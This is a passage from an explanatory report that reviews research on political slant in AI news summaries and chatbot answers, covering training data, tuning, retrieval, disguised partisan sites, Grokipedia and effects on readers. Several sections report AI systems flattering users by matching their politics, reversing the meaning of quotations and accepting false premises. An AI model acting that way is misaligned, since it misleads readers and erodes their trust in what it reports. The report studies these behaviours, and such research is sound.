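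The percentages can also mislead about what readers end up seeing. The sample had 4,203 articles hostile to Republicans and only 835 favourable ones, so the summaries softened far more hostile articles (about 950) than favourable ones (about 340), even though the rate was lower for hostile articles. If each text is scored −1, 0 or +1 for its stance towards Republicans, the articles average −0.24, while the summaries average between −0.20 and −0.21 in all three browsers. The average for Democrats rises by a similar amount, from −0.10 to between −0.06 and −0.07. Someone who read all of the summaries would therefore see both parties described slightly more favourably than someone who read all of the articles, though a person who read only summaries of articles that praise Republicans would mainly notice weaker praise.

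Older models may have leaned more clearly. Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral* (2025), had several well-known models summarise 20,344 articles on five disputed issues and found a consistent pro-Democratic trend, which stood out on gun control and healthcare. In the browser audit, the direction depended on the subject, so a statement such as "AI summaries lean left" is too general to be of much use. On guns, the browsers softened 36 percent of left-leaning articles and 28 percent of right-leaning ones. On immigration, they softened 16 percent of left-leaning articles and 36 percent of right-leaning ones.

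### Less anger, sometimes more fear

The browsers cut anger more than anything political. They toned it down in 56.1 percent of the articles that expressed it and added it to only 2.3 percent of those that didn't. They reduced fear less often, in 21.2 percent of fearful articles, and added it more often, to 11.7 percent of articles that had none.

Xia and colleagues read 70 articles to which all three browsers had added fear in their summaries. They found that the summaries had usually left out the hedges and background that made a threat seem manageable, and had seldom made things up. One article took 20 paragraphs, with quotations from both sides and detailed arithmetic, to explain why a promised government payment was unlikely to arrive. The summaries opened with the claim that the cheques were almost certainly not coming.

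In another case, only the order changed. A reporter had begun with the news that a fire was under control and then explained when it had started. The summaries put the events in chronological order, so they opened with the fire breaking out. They were as accurate as the original, but a reader who stopped after one sentence would have been alarmed instead of relieved.

Whether softening is an improvement depends on why the reporter chose the stronger words. A summary that called a massacre an incident would score well on most measures of neutrality. Xia and colleagues point out that a journalist's tone can convey how urgent or important an event is. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) goes further, treating the loss of journalists' morally charged wording as a fault in summaries and proposing a remedy.

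The audit also omits two hard-right outlets, Breitbart and ZeroHedge. Xia and colleagues wanted to include them, but the browsers kept declining to summarise their pages. The cause may be technical, since Comet responded that user or organisation settings prevented access to Breitbart. Either way, a reader who relies on summaries gets nothing from those outlets. This is a form of source selection that the percentages above don't include.

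### Several articles, or none

A chatbot that answers from several articles can draw more on some outlets than on others. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, tested this with 13 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They grouped articles about the same event, with left, centre and right outlets in each group, and asked the models for a comprehensive summary.

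The models consistently gave centrist material less space than its share of the articles and partisan material more. This is roughly the opposite of what the browsers did, but the measurement is cruder. Huang and colleagues labelled every article by its publisher, and for one of their measures they classified single sentences with software built to predict the ideology of whole articles. A sentence that accurately reports one party's argument can look partisan on its own, even if the next sentence gives the reply.

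They used five measures of fairness, and no model family did well on all of them. Two of the measures can conflict. A summary scores well on one if it represents its sources in proportion, and on the other if it gives the left, centre and right equal space. As with the Port Ellery facts, it can't do both unless the material is evenly divided. Deciding which of the two is neutral depends more on values than on software.

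Medium-sized models, with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), were usually fairer overall than the largest ones, which had 27 to 72 billion. The order in which the models received the articles made no significant difference. This is consistent with the preference for early material that Alessa and colleagues found, because they studied order within a single text.

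In *Fair or Framed?*, Yoo and Shin (2025) had seven models write news articles from interview statements rather than from an existing article. For each article, a model received a political topic and ten invented statements from left-wing and right-wing speakers, whom it had to quote. The models wrote 10,850 articles across 31 topics and different mixtures of opinion. Even when five speakers were on the left and five on the right, only 11 percent of the articles were neutral on average, and the share ranged from 6.5 percent for the worst model to 23.9 percent for the best.

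The instructions, however, described the model as a journalist who had no obligation to be neutral and was free to take any position. A human reporter with the same brief might well write an opinionated article too. Yoo and Shin argue that the prompt didn't cause the bias, because the models didn't divide their articles equally between left, neutral and right. But an invitation to take sides would itself make neutral articles rare, so the unequal split can't settle the matter. The experiment is better evidence of which side the models take when they are free to choose, which was mostly but not uniformly the left. A model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, wrote left-leaning articles 62 percent of the time, while 47 percent of GPT-4o's articles leaned right. In a separate test, GPT-4o had picked the left-wing statement out of a pair 98 percent of the time, so a model's answers to a political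 quiz may be a poor guide to the slant of the news it writes.

The treatment of quotations is more worrying, because the models were told to quote speakers without changing their meaning. Depending on the model, 33 to 38 percent of the quotations made a speaker from one side sound like a supporter of the other. In every model, more than half of these reversals made a right-wing speaker sound left-wing. Reversing a quotation goes beyond slant, since a fact-checker with the original statements would catch it. The rate is surprisingly high, and it depends on GPT-4o's labels. Yoo and Shin found that these labels agreed almost perfectly with human ones, but they checked only 150 articles about immigration, all written by the same model.

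### Why the results differ

| Study | The model's task | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pastorino and Moosavi | Summarise a BBC article in a sentence | Human summary | Larger models frame more often than people |
| Alessa and colleagues | Summarise an interview or a review | Source text | Tone changes in about a quarter of cases |
| Xia and colleagues | Summarise the page in a browser | Source article | About 31% of slanted articles softened |
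| Huang and colleagues | Combine several articles | Mix of viewpoints in the sources | Too little centrist material |
| Yoo and Shin | Write an article from ten statements | None; share of neutral articles | 11% neutral on balanced material |

Whether a model seems to add or remove slant depends mostly on what its text is compared with. Suppose an article has a slant of 5, a model's summary of it has a slant of 3, and a human's summary has a slant of 1. Researchers who compare the model's summary with the article will correctly report that the model removes slant, while those who compare it with the human's summary will correctly report that the model is more slanted than a person. None of these teams had the same judge rate an article, a human summary and a model's summary of the same story, which would show directly whether this happens.

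The teams also counted different things. Xia and colleagues looked for a lean to the left or right, or for or against a party, whereas Pastorino and Moosavi counted any interpretation. The sentence about a meat scandal is framed but has no obvious political lean, so Xia and colleagues would probably have rated it as ideologically neutral. A model could make the news both less partisan and more dramatic.

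The tasks gave the models different amounts of freedom. A one-sentence summary of the Port Ellery vote has room for the fare and perhaps one other fact. Mentioning the rescue of the evening routes favours the transit board, while mentioning the opposition at the hearing counts against it. A browser summary of several sentences can include both. A model that writes an article from scratch has the most freedom because no reporter's version constrains it.

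Newer models may also be better at this. The browser audit is the only one of the five studies to test products in use in 2026, and it has the most favourable result. But the companies that make the browsers may give their models hidden instructions to be neutral, so the improvement could come from the instructions rather than the models. Google, Microsoft and Perplexity can also change the models or the instructions at any time.

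Every team used software to label the texts, and most used language models. A model used as a judge will miss slant in another model's writing if both treat the same loaded phrases as neutral. If this happened when GPT-5.2 judged the browsers' summaries, it would have rated them as more neutral than many readers would, exaggerating how much slant the browsers remove. In FIFO, the same error would make the models' summaries look less framed relative to the human ones than they really are, so it can't explain why the larger models did worse than people.

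Finally, the mix of articles affects the result. A model can only add slant to a neutral article, but it can remove a lot from a strongly slanted one. BBC articles, which have to meet the broadcaster's impartiality rules, probably had little slant for the FIFO systems to remove. In the browser audit, 39 percent of the articles leaned one way or the other.

The audit's own rates show how much this matters. If browsers soften 31 percent of slanted articles and give a lean to 5.3 percent of neutral ones, the two effects balance when the slanted share s satisfies

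0.31 × s = 0.053 × (1 − s)

which gives s ≈ 0.15. Take a news agency that publishes 1,000 articles, of which 50 are slanted. The browsers would soften about 15 of those and add a lean to about 50 of the other 950. (The rates may differ between outlets, and some of the 50 would be GPT-5.2's mistakes.) The same summary button can thus remove slant for someone who reads partisan outlets and add a little for someone who reads a plain one.

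## Where does slant in a model's news come from, and who can put it there?

Suppose a Port Ellery resident asks a chatbot, "Why is the city hiking bus fares?" At least six things affect the answer, and different people control them.

| Stage | What happens | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The model learns to predict words from a huge collection of text | Anyone who publishes in bulk, and the developer who filters the collection |
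| Tuning | The developer trains the model further on example answers and on judgements of which answers are better | The developer and its raters |
| Standing instructions | Text that users rarely see tells the model how to behave in every conversation | The developer, or a company that builds the model into its own product |
| Retrieval | A search system finds pages for the model to use | Search engineers, publishers who allow or block access, and people who write pages to attract chatbots |
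| The question | The user's wording and earlier remarks become part of the model's input | The user |
| Compression | The model reduces the pages to a short answer | The developer and the operator, mostly through tuning and instructions |

Outsiders usually see only the question and the answer. If they measure a slant, they can't tell which of these stages it came from unless they can vary one stage and hold the others constant.

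### Training text

The best evidence on training text concerns Chinese state media. For *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected news that the Communist Party's Publicity Department had scripted for newspapers or that a state-backed app had distributed. They looked for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. Over 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the total, and this was about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the material.

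The researchers tested whether such text changes a model by giving Llama 2, an open model, extra training on different sets of Chinese documents. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no change. Unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

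Commercial developers don't publish their training text, so Waight and colleagues looked for indirect signs of the same influence. They asked GPT-3.5 questions in Chinese and in English, and nine assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which. The assistants picked the Chinese-language answer as more favourable to China's government 75 percent of the time, but about half the time when the questions weren't about China. The researchers also compared 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its language favoured its government, relative to answers in English. Messing, a co-author, later repeated the audits on current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers.

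People who write in Chinese may like China's government more than people who write in English do, even without scripts from the Publicity Department, and this could also explain the results of the language comparisons. The experiment with Llama 2 makes state media a plausible cause, but nobody outside the companies knows how closely the experiment resembles the way they train their models.

Training text can also lean politically without government involvement. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the text behind three open models. Only about 5 percent of the documents in the initial training collections had a political lean, but every collection had 1.7 to 2.6 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the text correlated strongly with those the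 models expressed (0.88 on average). This suggests that training text influences a model's stances, but eight issues are very few, and for one of the three models the correlation could be due to chance.

A simpler theory is that models favour the country where their developer is based. Chang, Weener and colleagues tested this in March 2025 by having four models rate world leaders on a five-point scale (*Do language models favor their home countries?*, Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025). The ratings mostly didn't fit the theory. Mistral's French model didn't rate Emmanuel Macron higher than the other models did. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, rated Volodymyr Zelenskyy very favourably while Musk was criticising him in public. China's DeepSeek consistently rated Macron above Xi Jinping, although it rated Xi higher than the three Western models did, and higher in Chinese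 than in English. This is roughly what one would expect if all four models had learned from similar, largely Western text, and something else had then raised DeepSeek's ratings of Xi.

These studies measured opinions about leaders and policies. No one seems to have traced the slant of a news summary back to a model's training text.

### Tuning and standing instructions

During tuning, people or other models rank several answers to the same prompt, and the developer adjusts the model to produce answers that would rank highly. As Timoneda (2026) explains in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the model learns to agree with its users. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that before tuning, most of the models it tested almost never changed an answer to follow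 a hint in the prompt. Tuning made the internal pattern behind such changes three to five times stronger.

Tuning may also strengthen a model's existing political lean. Ceron and colleagues followed one model, OLMo 3, through every stage of training. Its initial training text had fewer than two left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, while the example answers used for tuning had more than six. But the model's stances already leaned the same way before it was trained on those examples. Researchers don't yet know how much tuning changes the slant of news in particular.

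Less is known about standing instructions, because most companies keep them private. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, note that of the five leading systems they tested, only Grok and Claude have default instructions that outsiders can quote. *Don't Change My View* (2025) tested whether a change in instructions could be detected from a model's answers alone, using Grok 4's published instructions and a second version written with a conservative Christian slant. The method seemed to work, which suggests that outsiders can detect a change in instructions if they have answers from before and after it. The experiment didn't measure how much the instructions in commercial chatbots slant the news today.

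### Retrieval

A model can't have learned this morning's news from its training text, so it depends on a search. For two weeks in February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues turned each day's BBC stories in six languages into multiple-choice questions, 2,100 in total, and put them to six chatbots. The best four got over 90 percent right. Most errors came from the search. In 39 percent of the errors, the chatbot had found nothing useful, and in another 33 percent it had found a different source with different details. The study tested accuracy rather than slant, but the search also determines which true facts are available for an answer.

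Search results depend partly on legal restrictions and licensing deals. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5 percent of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2 percent, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none, even though every question came from a BBC story. The BBC restricts AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and has threatened to sue companies that ignore the restrictions. Suzgun and colleagues suspect that Grok's high rate reflects looser compliance with these restrictions rather than a better search engine. They also cite an analysis by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, which found no BBC articles in ChatGPT's answers about UK news and attributed this to licensing deals.

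Neither finding shows that the answers would have leaned differently with the BBC included. Testing that would require comparing a chatbot's answers before and after a publisher signs a deal or blocks a crawler, and there doesn't seem to be such a study. But the incentives are worrying, because newspapers that depend on subscriptions have a reason to keep crawlers out, while state-owned outlets, as Waight and colleagues point out, often give their articles away.

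The search can also favour one language. For questions in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. One BBC Hindi story reported that Indians make up 7 percent of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbots found English sources that put the figure at 10 to 12 percent and answered from those. (The researchers sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have exaggerated the preference for English.)

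People who want to influence a chatbot's answers can write pages for its search to find. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested this before the American midterm elections and published the results in Politico in September 2026. Its analysts asked seven chatbots about races linked to twelve partisan websites, six on the left and six on the right, that were made to look like local news. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2 percent of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

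The rates ranged from 70.8 percent for ChatGPT to 29.2 percent for Grok. Copilot and Perplexity were at 54.2 percent, Claude at 50, Gemini at 41.7 and Meta AI at 37.5. These figures are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot, and with so few, a rate of 50 percent has a margin of error of nearly 20 points. ChatGPT probably cited the sites more often than Grok, but the order of the five in between could easily be due to chance.

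Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 percent of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 percent. Those figures add up to 48.2, so apparently no answer balanced one side's disguised advertising by also citing the other's. NewsGuard observed that the left-leaning networks had published far more often in that period, so the search may have returned their sites more often because there were more articles to find, without any preference for the left.

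The audit doesn't show how often chatbots cite such sites in general, because NewsGuard chose its prompts with the twelve sites in mind. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its reliability ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. The figures may already be out of date, because NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that anyone who repeats one of its audits weeks later will probably get different answers.

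Reporters with no product to sell found much the same thing, though. For NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, for having the "most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon. All 16 stories the Beacon had published were about McCann. Huo also found that Google's products mostly avoided the Beacon and similar sites, so searching the web doesn't inevitably lead to this result.

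In *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, Werdmuller (2026) reports the results of Washington Post tests. ChatGPT cited an obscure site called the Ballot Brief in 22 percent of its answers about the election, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75 percent. One man runs the site and uses AI to write it.

Chatbots seem to handle false material better than material that is accurate but one-sided. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia, and the chatbots handled them surprisingly well. Fact-checkers had already debunked those stories, so a search could find the correction. A page that accurately describes one candidate's plan and ignores the other's contains no false claim for fact-checkers to debunk.

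A study by the company Forum AI points the same way. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90 percent of the time, while nearly 36 percent contained a factual error. If those two figures cover the same answers, over half of the answers contained no factual error but failed anyway. (A test that 90 percent of answers fail must also have quite a strict standard.)

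### The question and the short answer

The Port Ellery resident asked why the city was "hiking" fares, and may have complained about the buses earlier in the conversation. Timoneda tested whether a chatbot's answers depend on such cues from the user, with 7,500 scripted conversations across six companies' systems. The scripts were identical except for the user's politics, which the user revealed in small talk before asking about a political issue.

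On abortion, GPT moved towards the view the user seemed to hold. Grok did this for conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. Claude took a position with 35 percent of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, and Google's Gemma refused everyone. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems gave all users essentially the same answer. All six agreed with the user's opinion of pineapple on pizza, so they can all adapt to users. Their restraint on politics therefore reflects how their developers built them.

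Timoneda's scripts asked for the system's opinion. A request for news might produce less flattery, because the model has sources to report, or more, because nobody notices which facts it left out. There is some evidence that a question can affect how a model uses sources. Suzgun and colleagues took a set of questions about American news and altered one fact in each. One question attributed a statistic to the conservative Heritage Foundation when it came from the Center for Progressive Reform. Four chatbots answered 88 to 96 percent of the normal questions correctly, but only 19 to 70 percent of the altered ones. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64 percent of the time. If a false detail can have this effect, a loaded word like "hiking" might affect which articles a chatbot finds and uses, but this has not been measured.

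Compression is easier to study because researchers can remove retrieval by giving the model an article. In the audit of browser summaries, which used this method, the summaries removed slant more often than they added it. A short answer can also lose the words that show how certain or final something is. Suzgun and colleagues attributed only 23 of the 1,497 errors they classified to a lost or misplaced qualifier, such as "enacted" for "proposed". Their multiple-choice format probably hid most such losses, since the right option already contained the right wording.

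### Accident or decision?

A newspaper owner who wants slanted coverage needs editors and reporters to produce it story by story, and some of them will object or tell a rival paper. A chatbot's operator can change the standing instructions once, and the change applies to every answer. Governments can get the same result by pressuring the operator. If the instructions affect only selection and emphasis, fact-checkers will find nothing wrong with any single answer.

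Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI's model writes, contains an example of slanted wording. Wikipedia reports neutrally that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a law in 2019 banning abortion once a foetal heartbeat is detectable. Grokipedia's version of the sentence is also accurate, but it begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate", which sounds like praise.

Sometimes a developer announces its choice. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the makers of a European language model filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training text. They argue that Russian law suppresses other views on certain topics, so an unfiltered sample of Russian web pages would mostly repeat the government's position on them. The Russian government would presumably call the filter slanted. Because the developers published what they did and why, others can at least debate the choice.

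The intent behind the imitation news sites is also fairly clear. NPR couldn't establish who runs the Kalamazoo Beacon, but publishing 16 articles about one candidate under the name of a local newspaper is unlikely to be an accident. The chatbots' part in spreading these sites was probably unintentional, because they spread sites from both parties and OpenAI has no obvious reason to promote a House candidate in Michigan.

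Some of the evidence that Chinese models are slanted on purpose comes from the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. When Chang and colleagues asked DeepSeek to rate Xi Jinping, its reasoning included a reminder to acknowledge his role in China's development "while avoiding commentary on domestic policies". Its answer then expressed resolute support for his leadership. Written reasoning isn't a reliable record of why a model does something, and a model could pick up such caution from Chinese web pages. But Messing's comparison of nine current models makes the web-page explanation harder to believe, because DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in English as well as in Chinese. State media in the training data should mainly affect answers in Chinese, so the lean in English suggests that the developer did something more, or chose very different training text.

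Other Chinese systems have a similar problem with outright falsehoods. An August 2026 audit, listed among NewsGuard's *Reports*, found that seven leading Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53 percent of the time. This is consistent with political control, but we can't tell from the overall figure whether the cause is government orders or a shortage of Chinese-language corrections for the chatbots to find when they search.

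The evidence on whether Grok's slant is deliberate is mixed. Waight and colleagues mention that xAI has acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software steered the chatbot towards a specific political topic. Someone probably made that change on purpose, because a bug would be unlikely to single out one subject, but that doesn't show whether the company's leaders wanted it. Timoneda found that Grok 3 accommodated both liberal and conservative users on abortion, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. This shift could be a decision or a side effect of retraining, and xAI discloses too little for an outsider to tell which.

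Grokipedia offers a better test, because its articles are public and Wikipedia provides a comparison. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) used software to estimate how conservative the author of each politician's biography seemed. In February 2026, 89 percent of Republicans' biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. Among Democrats the figure was 53 percent, and their average barely moved. For politicians with a voting record in Congress, the researchers then fitted a line to the November articles:

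shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology

Ideology here is a score from roll-call votes, negative for liberals and positive for conservatives. A Republican at +0.5 shifts right by about 0.18, and a Democrat at −0.4 shifts left by about 0.02. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum rather than favouring a party, perhaps because the model writes about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. That would be an accident of how the model writes. But the stretch isn't centred. A politician with a score of exactly zero also moves right, by 0.067, and only those to the left of about −0.3 move left. (Zero on this scale isn't a natural definition of neutral, so the offset isn't proof of favouritism either.)

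They also checked for favours to Musk's allies. Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000 shifted by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for Republicans in similar races without its money, a difference that could easily be chance. This is decent evidence that nobody was making particular candidates' biographies more flattering. It can't rule out a general instruction to write from a right-wing perspective, which would affect every article equally.

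In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four models judge the neutrality of articles about members of government, and Grok rated its own encyclopedia as biased. So Grokipedia's slant probably isn't just Grok's idea of neutral writing, and the instructions or the sources may have contributed. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) found that Grokipedia's articles on American and British legislators tend to cite fewer high-quality sources and more low-quality ones than Wikipedia's. Weaker sources could slant the articles without anyone intending it, though someone may also have deliberately chosen which sources to trust.

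Chinese state media probably ended up in Western models' training text by accident. The Publicity Department wrote its scripts for Chinese newspaper readers, and Waight and colleagues think any influence on models so far has been indirect and unintentional. They worry that it will become deliberate, because governments now know that text they publish freely online can change what foreign chatbots tell people.

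## Do readers' opinions move when a language model tells them what happened?

A slanted answer may not change a reader's opinion, because people skim, they often have a view already, and the slant may be too faint to matter. The experiments that come closest to testing this used two episodes from American history, search pages about health, one rewritten news story and a voting reform. They mostly measured reactions right after a single session, and none followed people as they read their usual news.

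### Two episodes from history

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about two little-known events. One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was a campaign that began in 1968, when student groups called the Third World Liberation Front demanded that universities teach the histories and cultures of students of colour.

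The researchers randomly gave each person one of four versions of both stories. The first came from Wikipedia, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the other three. For the default version, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher and did not mention politics. For the liberal and conservative versions, they first gave it a set of political opinions taken from survey questions. All the summaries were factually accurate.

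After each story, people answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (d) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
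| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |

A d of 0.14 means that a randomly chosen reader of the default summaries is more liberal than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the texts had the same effect. The figure for the liberal version is 58 percent. On the scale Shu and colleagues use, 3 is moderate and 4 is somewhat liberal. They describe the move from 3.47 to 3.57 as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, which makes a change of a tenth of a point sound larger than it is.

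Even when nobody had asked the model for a slant, its summaries moved readers about half as far as the ones it wrote from a liberal point of view.

However, the effect of the default summaries is uncertain. When the researchers looked at liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, they found no significant effect in any group. The groups may have been too small to show one. About 480 people read each version, so if a third of them belonged to each group, a true difference of 0.1 points would reach significance only about a quarter of the time. But Shu and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which can measure support for there being no effect, and found moderate support for that in each group. This is hard to reconcile with the overall result. If the default summaries had no effect in any group, their readers could have ended up more liberal on average only because more liberals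 happened to get them. The default summaries probably do have an effect, but one somewhat smaller than 0.14 points.

The result also depends on the choice of Wikipedia as the baseline. GPT-4o's summaries left people slightly more liberal than Wikipedia's did, but this would also happen if GPT-4o were neutral and Wikipedia leaned to the right. The researchers picked Wikipedia because people use it to look up history, and they don't claim it is unbiased.

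Both stories were also about left-wing movements. A clear and lively account of a strike might make strikes more appealing whatever the writer's politics. Shu and colleagues did find that GPT-4o's default summaries of many other events, including anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans, tended to have a liberal framing. This suggests the model has a general lean, but the experiment didn't test whether summaries of those events change readers' opinions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may lean more, less or in another direction.

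The conservative summaries significantly affected only readers who were already conservative, moving them by 0.17 points. The liberal ones moved all three groups by about 0.2 points. Shu and colleagues suggest that a conservative prompt may conflict with the model's own tendencies and so produce a less convincing text. Another possibility is that liberals resisted more. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) found no such asymmetry in conversations. People who talked to a slanted model shifted their opinions and budget choices towards its bias, whichever party they had supported.

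Several features of the history experiment probably made the effect larger than it would be in the news. The events were obscure, so readers had few facts of their own to compare with the summary, and they saw no competing account. The researchers also excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a text, as many real readers do. A browser summary, by contrast, starts from a reporter's article, which limits what the model can write. In the audit of browser summaries, only about 5 percent of neutral articles gained a lean. However, Xia and colleagues found that when a neutral article did shift, it was more likely to move towards its outlet's usual politics than away from them. People who rely on one outlet would therefore mostly get more of the slant they already get.

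### Better memory for the facts

Readers of a slanted summary don't necessarily learn less. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested how well people remembered facts from AI and human summaries, apparently in the same experiment with the same 1,912 people. People who read GPT-4o's default version answered more questions correctly than those who read Wikipedia (d = 0.48). A randomly chosen reader of the AI summaries would outscore a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 63 percent of the time.

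An earlier experiment with 193 people produced the same figure when the AI text was compared with a blog post by experts on labour history. That comparison was less fair, because the researchers had given the model the quiz questions and answers and told it to cover them. In the larger experiment, they wrote the questions afterwards and used only ones that readers could answer from any version. Karell and colleagues think that AI summaries are easier to remember because they are easier to read, and the AI sentences did tend to be shorter than Wikipedia's.

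The liberal and conservative summaries also improved recall, and readers of the conservative version did slightly better than readers of the other two. So a person who reads a slanted summary can end up knowing more facts than someone who reads an encyclopedia, while their opinion moves in the direction of the slant.

The quiz covered only facts that appeared in every version, so it couldn't measure what people had failed to learn. A high score on such a quiz is evidence that a summary is clear, but not that it is fair. Someone who read the hostile summary from Port Ellery could correctly answer questions about the fare, the hearing and the evening routes without learning that most riders in a survey had accepted the rise.

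### A summary above the search results

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested a setting closer to everyday use. They showed 2,004 Americans an imitation search page about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results in random order, of which four stressed the benefits, four stressed the harms and four were neutral. Most people also saw a 100-word AI summary, either above the results or halfway down. The control group saw only the results.

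GPT-4o wrote the summaries from the headlines and snippets on the page, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. All the information in a summary therefore also appeared elsewhere on the same page.

Compared with the control group, people's views moved towards the summary by these amounts, in standard deviations:

| What the researchers measured | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
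|---|---|---|
| Attitude, such as whether raw milk is good or bad | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Intention, such as whether to drink it | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.21 |
| Support for a related policy, such as restricting its sale | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.23 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that summaries influenced all three outcomes. For intentions and policy support, that conclusion comes from a joint test of both kinds of summary, and only the harm summaries had a significant effect on their own. The difference between the two kinds wasn't significant, so the results don't show that warnings work better than praise. People rated the harm summaries as more useful but didn't trust them more.

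The summaries had a surprisingly large effect on attitudes. People who read a benefit summary ended up about half a standard deviation away from people who read a harm summary, even though everyone had the same facts on the screen, including four results that supported the other side. A difference that large is at the top of the range one would expect from articles with different facts on an unfamiliar subject.

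Reading time offers a possible explanation. People who saw a summary spent no longer on the page than the control group, although they had about 100 more words to read. They presumably read the summary and skipped some of the results. If so, the summary changed which facts people took in, even though it added none to the page. This would be a selection effect through the same mechanism as in the experiments on search rankings.

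Placing the summary at the top of the page rather than in the middle moved attitudes further for both kinds of summary, but had no significant effect on intentions or policy support. For harm summaries, the estimated shift in attitudes was about 0.35 standard deviations at the top and 0.18 in the middle, so even a summary that people had to scroll to had an effect.

This experiment differs from real searching in ways that could push the result in either direction. People couldn't click on the results, so they had no way to check a claim. The sources had invented names, which took away a cue readers normally use to decide what to believe. But the researchers also picked the subject, and somebody worried about what to feed a child would probably read more carefully.

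There are two more reasons not to treat the experiment as a direct test of accurate news. First, the researchers prompted the model to write fully one-sided summaries, whereas a search company's ordinary summary of the same twelve results would probably mention both benefits and harms. Second, some of the material was wrong, and the researchers corrected it for participants at the end. The experiment therefore shows that a one-sided summary can change attitudes, but part of the effect may have come from false claims.

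### Who is easiest to move

Benefit summaries changed attitudes more among people who knew less about the subject. This fits the earlier research on framing, which found the largest effects on unfamiliar subjects. But familiarity made no clear difference to the effect of harm summaries, possibly because people pay attention to a warning even when they think they know the subject.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) tested a similar question with ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates instead of choosing one. The researchers picked it because few people know about it. People used an AI system whose search returned information either for or against the reform, and the AI was either neutral in tone or highly sycophantic, flattering the user. The slant of the information strongly affected people's attitudes to the reform. Flattery had a smaller, separate effect. People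 who had already heard of ranked-choice voting were less affected by both.

The two experiments had conflicting results on trust in AI. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, people with more trust in AI were more persuaded by benefit summaries, and harm summaries had more effect on their intentions and policy views. In the voting experiment, people who trusted AI were less susceptible to slanted information.

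The two studies may disagree partly because they measured trust at different times. Xu and colleagues measured it after people had seen the page, so finding the summary convincing might have led people to report more trust in AI. Trust would then look like a cause of persuasion when it was a result. The voting experiment used people's prior trust and treated it separately from what psychologists call the machine heuristic, the assumption that a machine is objective because it is a machine. That assumption made people more susceptible. Trust that comes from using AI a lot and knowing where it fails might well offer some protection. Neither result is a good basis for predicting who is vulnerable until somebody repeats the comparison with trust measured beforehand.

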